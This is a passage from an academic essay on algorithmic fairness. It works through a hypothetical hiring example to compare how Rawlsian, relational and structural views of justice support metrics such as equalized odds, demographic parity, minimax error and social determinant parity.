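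The outcome depends on how the recruits perform and on whether their success makes training easier for those who come after them. Hu and Chen assume that firms can observe performance and that all firms follow the entry rule. They find that the new equilibrium can leave some people better off and no one worse off, but only under particular market conditions.

A model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) shows how a similar policy can fail. If employers meet a quota by lowering their standards for one group, its members may have less reason to train, because they expect to be hired without training. Employers' low opinion of the group then remains accurate, and the quota has to continue. Hu and Chen reduce this danger by leaving permanent jobs open to competition, so that recruits still have a reason to perform well.

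### Evidence that could decide between the models

These models are compatible because Liu and colleagues consider people who are hurt by a failed loan, while Hu and Chen consider people who are made more productive by a first job. For any real system, the important facts are how people just below the usual cut-off do when they get a chance, and what happens to those who don't get one.

A lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants just below its threshold and comparing them for several years with similar applicants it refused. If most of the borrowers repaid and their scores rose, the lender had been too strict. If many defaulted and then had trouble renting a flat, Liu and colleagues' warning would apply. The sample would have to be small because the experiment could harm people.

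For hiring, researchers would need places that introduced an entry-level parity rule at different times and later dropped it. They would have to track both the first recruits and the next generation's training decisions, and check whether the gap reopened after the rule ended. The pymetrics data can't settle this because they stop at the recommendation and don't show who got the job, trained for something else or gave up looking.

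The closest evidence comes from human hiring. Conrad Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American employers that had to follow affirmative action rules while they held federal contracts. In the five years after an employer first came under the rules, the black share of its workforce rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. This supports Hu and Chen's claim that a temporary rule can have lasting effects. But Miller thinks the effect lasted partly because employers had learned to screen applicants better, so the change may have been in the firms rather than in the next generation's training. An employer that buys its screening from a vendor might not learn this, unless the vendor also had to follow the rule.

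## Which fairness metrics count on each view

A temporary hiring rule can have lasting effects if it gives more people the chance to become qualified. Most fairness metrics can't measure these effects, because they take applicants' qualifications as given and compare only how a tool then treats people. Views about the site of justice differ on whether qualifications should be taken as given, so they support different metrics.

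### Equal talent, unequal training

In the earlier hiring example, a firm's tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each of two groups of 100. Group A has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 30. Suppose 60 people in each group have the same talent for the job and the same ambition to do it. All 60 in group A had good training. In group B only 30 did, and the other 30 are unqualified only because they lacked that training.

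| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Talented and qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Talented but untrained | 0 | 30 |
| Other unqualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Talented people selected | 48 | 24 + 6 = 30 |
| A talented person's chance of selection | 80% | 50% |
| Qualified people rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified people selected | 8 | 14 |
| Errors in all | 20 | 20 |

Equalized odds still holds, because the tool has not changed. The tool also makes 20 errors in each group. If every other available tool would make more than 20 in at least one group, this one also satisfies a minimax rule for errors, which makes the highest group error rate as low as possible. Yet a talented person in group A has an 80% chance of an interview, while an equally talented and ambitious person in group B has a 50% chance. If the groups are social classes, fair equality of opportunity forbids this gap. The tool rejects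 24 of B's talented but untrained applicants, and an auditor would count all of those rejections as correct.

No real firm could draw up this table, because nobody can directly observe talent apart from upbringing. By the time people apply for a job, years of schooling have shaped their skills, and probably their ambitions too. Researchers could at best estimate how much talent a group has. For example, the firm could offer training to 20 of B's 70 unqualified applicants, chosen by lottery. If 30 of the 70 have the talent, about nine of the 20 should become qualified. That result would support the assumption that 30 have the talent, but it wouldn't identify the talented people among the other 50.

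### Remedies for the gap

Assume the firm can interview as many people as it likes, so inviting one applicant never takes a place from another. It could then try to raise the chances of B's talented applicants in several ways.

| Change | People selected from B | Talented person's chance in B | Qualified among those selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 50% | 63% |
| Train 20 more talented people | 50 | 70% | 80% |
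| Train all 30 | 56 | 80% | 86% |
| Select as many from B as from A, adding unqualified people at random | 56 | 63% | 43% |
| Select all qualified people in B and 60% of the unqualified | 72 | 80% | 42% |

Training raises a talented person's chance from 20% to 80%. Averaged over 60 people, that increase adds one percentage point to the group's chance for each person trained, so training 20 more people raises the average to 70%. Equalized odds holds before and after the training, and B still has 20 errors, so an auditor who tracked only those two measures would find no improvement.

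The firm could instead leave training alone and change B's selection rates. Its tool can't distinguish untrained talent from other unqualified applicants, so a talented person's average chance in B is:

(30 × TPR + 30 × FPR) / 60 = (TPR + FPR) / 2

This reaches 80% only if the true and false positive rates add up to 1.6. Even a tool that selected every qualified person in B would also have to select 60% of the unqualified ones. The firm would interview 42 unqualified people, 24 of whom would lack both the talent and the training. If places were limited, many of them would displace someone who could do the job.

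Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, doesn't produce equal opportunity in this example. It gives B as many interviews as A, but most of the additional ones go to people without the talent. Truly equal opportunity would, however, produce demographic parity here. If the firm could recognise talent directly and selected 80% of talented people and 20% of the rest, it would select 56 from each group.

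These figures support Rawls's reliance on schools and other institutions, but they make it look better than it is because they are based on the assumptions that training always works and that the 30 people who missed it can wait.

### The four-fifths rule

The firm's tool fails the four-fifths test in American employment guidance because B's selection rate is only 38/56, or 0.68, of A's. It fails this test even though it satisfies equalized odds. But it would also fail if the 30 unqualified people in B had never wanted the training.

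Passing the rule proves little about opportunity. The firm could pass by selecting seven more unqualified people from B at random, which would bring the ratio to 45/56, just over 0.80. A talented person's chance of selection in B would rise only to 55%. If 20 more people had training, the ratio would be 0.89 and the firm would pass easily, but a talented person's chance would still be ten percentage points lower in B than in A.

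A fixed ratio can flag noise in small groups, and Ferrara points out that it can also miss important differences between large ones. If a firm has 100,000 applicants from each group and interviews 56,000 from group A and 46,000 from group B, it passes with a ratio of 0.82, although group B gets 10,000 fewer interviews. Ferrara recommends statistical tests suited to each group's size, and says auditors should work out beforehand the smallest difference they could detect. These tests would make the warning more reliable, but they can't show why the groups differ.

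### Which differences should a metric take as given?

The choice of metric depends on a moral assumption about what people are accountable for, as Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, make clear. They divide the influences on a person's outcome into circumstance, c, such as social class, and "effort", e, which is shorthand for everything that can justify unequal outcomes. For Rawls this includes talent and ambition. A policy satisfies their version of Rawls's principle if, for any circumstances c and c′ and any level of effort e:

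F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

F is the distribution of the benefit u that people get from the policy. People who make the same effort must have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

Equalized odds is a case of this condition if being qualified properly measures effort, which means that all qualified people must be equally accountable for being qualified, and all unqualified people for being unqualified. Heidari and colleagues note that the condition also requires effort to be independent of circumstance. The 30 untrained people in B do not meet this requirement. If we replace qualifications with talent and ambition, the condition requires equal chances for the 60 talented people in each group, and the tool fails by 30 percentage points.

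Heidari and colleagues can derive demographic parity from the same condition by assuming that everyone has an equal claim to be selected, so B's 40 less talented applicants have the same claim as its 60 talented ones. Two metrics that often conflict can therefore both count as Rawlsian, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. The framework shows the assumptions behind each metric, but Heidari and colleagues leave the hardest part to others, which is deciding what people are accountable for.

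They also consider the economist John Roemer's alternative, which compares people by their rank among others in the same circumstances. Suppose Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob under the Rawlsian condition, but the same prospects as Ben under Roemer's, because she and Ben are each the most educated applicant of their own sex.

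In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) see the appeal of Roemer's approach because they think nobody can separate effort from circumstance. A child in a circus family may practise hard because her parents teach her, and they may teach her more because she practises hard. But the paper points out that ranking people within groups doesn't help an employer choose between the best people from different groups. Employers also need people who can do the work now, not people who could have done it if they had grown up elsewhere.

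Arif Khan and colleagues add that by the time a tool makes its decision, it is too late to give people the opportunities Rawls had in mind. They suggest using some decisions to prepare people for later ones. A law firm could shortlist every certified paralegal, choose among them by lottery and train the people it hires. This would help people whose certificates are less impressive than their ability, but not those who never had the chance to get a certificate, such as B's 30 untrained applicants. To reach them, the firm would have to lower its entry requirement and spend more on training.

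In a textbook, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan match metrics to three views of equal opportunity, which Kong (2025) sets out in a table in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* They match the narrow view, that similarly qualified people should have similar chances, to calibration. They match the broad view, which resembles Rawls's, to demographic parity, though they think this view mainly concerns institutions such as schools. They prefer a middle view, on which decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications that result from injustice, and they associate it with equal error rates. The hiring example counts against that association, because the tool has equal error rates but makes no allowance for B's worse training.

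Kong criticizes all three views for being only about distributing opportunities. A model can also reinforce stereotypes or treat some people as inferiors, which is wrong even if nobody misses out on a job because of it. This is an important addition, but it doesn't determine how many of B's applicants the firm should interview.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give group metrics a more limited role. In their view, a theory of justice describes an ideal distribution, and the metrics test whether the inevitable departures from it fall more heavily on some groups. If every qualified applicant should get an interview, the tool fails 12 of 60 in A and 6 of 30 in B, or 20% in each group. If every talented applicant should get one, it fails 20% in A and 50% in B.

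This explains well why people can agree on the numbers but disagree about fairness. But an organisation can spread its departures from a bad ideal evenly across groups, so a good result on the metric is only as valuable as the ideal behind it. The account also fits Rawls less well than it fits other theorists. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that they start from ideals for individuals and bring in groups to check for bias, whereas the difference principle compares social positions from the start.

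### Minimax rules and the worst off

Other researchers start from the difference principle and try to do as well as possible for whichever group a model serves worst. Their minimax rule chooses the model h that makes the following quantity as small as possible, where g ranges over the groups:

max over g of error(h, g)

*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) calls a model of this kind the "Rawls classifier". In *MinMax fairness*, Barsotti and Koçer (2022) defend the approach at more length. They argue that people who didn't know their own position would want to improve the worst position, and that for a predictive model this means reducing the largest errors.

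Barsotti and Koçer, who work at the Dutch bank ING, think their approach avoids several problems with metrics that require parity between groups. Nobody has to choose among rival definitions of parity, and a bank can't improve its result by serving the better-off group worse. The bank also doesn't need to know anyone's race or disability, because engineers can look for clusters of people about whom the model is often wrong and give those cases more weight in training. This might protect people whose disadvantage nobody had thought to record.

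However, under their formal definition, a model is fair if it makes no more systematic errors for one subgroup than for others. This parity condition can conflict with minimax. Suppose one tool has an error rate of 20% in both groups, and another has 10% in A and 19% in B. Minimax favours the second tool, which is better for both groups, but only the first meets the definition.

A more serious difficulty is that errors are a poor measure of how well off people are. Rejecting B's 24 applicants who have talent but no training does not count as an error, so giving more weight to errors would never help them. Minimax also treats a mistaken interview and a mistaken rejection as equally bad, although an applicant would much prefer the interview. And a high error rate may only mean that a group is hard to predict, as in Hedden's example of the coins and rooms, where nobody had suffered any disadvantage.

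The rule also compares the wrong people for Rawls's purposes. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that most work of this kind compares groups, but it applies minimax to individuals. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes methods that use the decision process itself to identify the least advantaged group. Under both approaches, as with Gabriel's use of the difference principle, the worst-off people a system affects may not be the worst off in society.

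Stefan Buijsman avoids some of these problems in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* by looking at welfare rather than error. He would choose a metric that tracks whichever kind of mistake does most harm to the worst off. In lending, the most harmful mistake is probably a loan the borrower can't repay, so he would measure false positives. In diagnosing cancer, it is more likely to be a missed case, so he would measure false negatives. He would also check how a system affects poor people, who are missed by most audits because these cover only characteristics such as race and sex.

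In one study he discusses, researchers retrained a biased mortgage model so that it approved 12,494 black applicants instead of 4,722. The average loan to a black applicant fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. Under the difference principle, the new model is better if black applicants gain more from the additional mortgages than they lose through defaults. But the researchers didn't report how many of the new borrowers would be unable to repay.

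For jobs and education, Buijsman gives priority to fair equality of opportunity. Ideally, an auditor would test whether people's social background causes them to get fewer places, but this needs a reliable causal model, which is rarely available. He therefore suggests demographic parity, possibly only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the hiring example, the tool already satisfies this metric if the comparison is among qualified people, because it selects 80% of them in both groups. If parity is instead required across all applicants, the selection rate for B's talented applicants still reaches only 63%.

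### Adjusting scores because of an unjust background

When the basic structure is unjust, equal error rates may do unequal harm. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Zhang argues that courts using pretrial risk scores should therefore give black defendants lower scores than white defendants with the same record. She doesn't defend using such scores in general, and thinks ending pretrial detention might be fairer still.

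Her argument draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, on which people need certain basic capabilities to live together as equals. They must be able to stay healthy and safe, work, learn, and take part in civic life. Detention threatens all of these capabilities because it exposes people to violence and disease, can make them lose their jobs, and makes it hard to vote. Where many residents are already in jail, detaining more people also harms others in the neighbourhood, for instance by separating children from parents and breaking up the networks through which neighbours find work. Black neighbourhoods in America are more often in this situation because of past and present injustice.

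This could change the threshold for detaining a defendant. Suppose a court should detain him only if the expected harm of releasing him exceeds the harm of detention. If his crime would do 20 units of harm and detention would do 10, the court should detain him only if the chance that he will commit it is above 50%. If detention would also do 4 units of harm to his neighbourhood, the threshold rises to 70%. Zhang would keep the adjustment even if predictions were perfect, and release some black defendants who were certain to commit minor crimes.

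She considers the objection that courts would treat similar defendants differently, and replies that she is concerned with just results rather than uniform procedures. She also considers the objection that the public would be less safe. She replies that detention itself makes some people more likely to offend later, and that in Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants committed a violent crime before trial. She would leave the exact balance between fairness and safety to be decided democratically.

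Zhang's argument is about neighbourhoods with high rates of incarceration, but race identifies them only roughly. A black defendant from a suburb where few people are jailed would get a lower score, while a white defendant from a street where half the fathers are in jail would not. Zhang accepts that the details should depend on local incarceration rates and that the argument may extend to other communities. A rule based on those rates would fit her reasons better, though it would still have to take account of victims, many of whom may live in the same neighbourhoods.

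### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi and colleagues propose a four-step test that locates the problem in the evidence rather than in the harm a decision does. An auditor identifies the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome, decides whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, imagines a nearby world without it, and asks whether the connection would survive.

They illustrate the test with three patients who would benefit less than others from a scarce drug. One has a gene that stops the drug working properly. Another has diabetes, partly because her neighbourhood lacks decent food and healthcare, and the diabetes also makes the drug work less well. A third has unstable housing and can't store the drug safely. The gene and the diabetes pass the test because the drug would work less well for these two patients in any society, but the housing problem fails because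 a just society would solve it.

The implications of failing the test depend on how an organisation wants to use the information. Failure is a reason for caution about refusing the third patient the drug, but also a reason to use the same information to help her, perhaps by arranging storage or transport. Similarly, a city could use crime data that fail the test to decide where to put street lights rather than where to send patrols.

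One objection is that nobody knows what a just society would be like. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. In a world without segregation, witnesses would surely still recognise suspects, but postcodes would probably be much less useful for predicting who repays a loan. The reply is convincing for clear cases. It is harder to say whether a previous conviction, for example, would still predict crime, and Loi and colleagues leave that open.

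The hiring example shows a different limit of the test. An applicant's employment gap may fail the test if she couldn't find affordable childcare. But a good skills assessment would pass, because skilled people do the work better in any society. The firm could therefore remove all the evidence that fails and still reject 24 talented people whom nobody had trained. Loi and colleagues could reply, as in the diabetes case, that the remedy lies in the institutions that caused the problem. That is reasonable, but it means evidence can pass their test while opportunity remains very unequal.

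### Measuring places as well as people

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that auditors should measure those institutions. They use "social determinant" to mean a condition that people share because of where they live or which institutions they use, and that depends heavily on social decisions. School funding in an area is an example. A postcode is not, because a government can improve the schools within it but not the postcode itself.

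They propose "Social Determinant Parity", which compares a system's results across places with different conditions, such as richer and poorer areas. This can reveal differences within a demographic group that an audit by race and sex alone would miss. Using American census data for California, Tang and colleagues found that the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one American healthcare system, white women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening several years later than white women in richer areas, although the same guideline applied to both.

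In the hiring example, suppose that 50 of group B's applicants went to badly funded schools and that none of them is qualified. They include the 30 talented people who lacked training. The tool selects 10 of these 50 (20%) and 84 of group B's other 150 applicants (56%). This gap of 36 percentage points is twice the 18-point gap between groups A and B, and it suggests that school funding is what needs fixing.

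Tang and colleagues also argue that policies aimed only at demographic groups can overlook disadvantaged people. In their model, when a college reserves places for an underrepresented minority, other applicants from a poor region may need higher scores than minority applicants from a rich one. But they assume that race makes no difference to preparation among applicants from the same region, which leaves out discrimination within schools. A college that relied on region alone could miss that injustice.

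The census figures don't prove that living in a deprived area lowers people's incomes, since people with low incomes may move to places they can afford. Averages for a large area can also be inaccurate for individual residents. To compare places, an auditor needs to link applicants to detailed information about where they live, which could threaten their privacy. Tang and colleagues suggest keeping exact addresses in restricted databases and giving developers only broader measures, such as a deprivation score. Even good data wouldn't settle whether the firm, the schools or the government should act on the gap.

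### What each view would measure

Someone who judges decisions one at a time can defend the hiring tool if it treats equally qualified people alike and makes mistakes at the same rate in each group. Someone who accepts predictive justice would also ask whether a better model could be more accurate for the disadvantaged group. Neither needs to know how many untrained people have talent.

For a follower of Rawls, the difference between 80% and 50% is the most important fact in the example, but it is evidence primarily against the schools and only secondarily against the firm. Demographic parity is only a rough sign that opportunity is equal. The difference principle requires a different measure, the lifetime prospects of people in the worst-off position. An audit of a single tool cannot measure those prospects. Because several employers may share a tool, researchers also have to count the people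 whom all of them reject.

Those who judge the whole organisation can use any of the metrics as a warning sign, but they also want to know whether the tool identifies good workers at all and what happens to the people it rejects. Writers who follow Young would look further back, at who controls training, housing and jobs.

No statistic measures personal virtue, since a careless engineer and a conscientious one might produce tools with identical error rates. On Cohen's approach, it is useful to compare the design a company chose with the lawful designs it could have chosen. If the firm could have tested applicants' ability to learn the job, it can't call rejecting B's untrained talent necessary without explaining why it didn't use such a test.

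| View | What to judge | Whom or what to compare | Period | Metrics that count | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision must be fair | Single decisions | People who are similar for the task, or equally qualified people in different groups | The moment of decision | Individual fairness, equalized odds, calibration | Applicants' records, later performance, an agreed measure of similarity |
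| Predictive justice | A model's predictions | Advantaged and disadvantaged groups | While the model is in use | Accuracy for each group at several thresholds, compared with what a better model could achieve | Group membership, true outcomes, results from alternative models |
| Basic structure | Main institutions, including AI systems that belong to them | People with equal talent and ambition from different classes, and the worst-off position under different arrangements | Whole lives | Chances by social origin, prospects of the worst off, share of people rejected everywhere | Linked records of family background, schooling, jobs and income, with estimates of talent |
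| Whole organisation | Goals, policies, staff and software together | People's treatment under this process and under feasible alternatives | From before the decision to its after-effects | Selection and error rates as warnings, usefulness of the tool, harm done, success of appeals | Final decisions, staff overrides, later outcomes, tests of other policies |
| Structural injustice | Social processes that create disadvantage | Groups and places with different power and resources | Generations | Gaps by area deprivation or school funding, unequal harm from the same error | Local data on schools, housing and policing, and accounts from the people affected |
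| Personal virtue and developers' duties | Choices that the law leaves open | The chosen design and other lawful designs | From design to each later update | Number of capable people excluded by each design, and the cost of including them | Internal tests, costs, and records of what developers knew and why they chose as they did |
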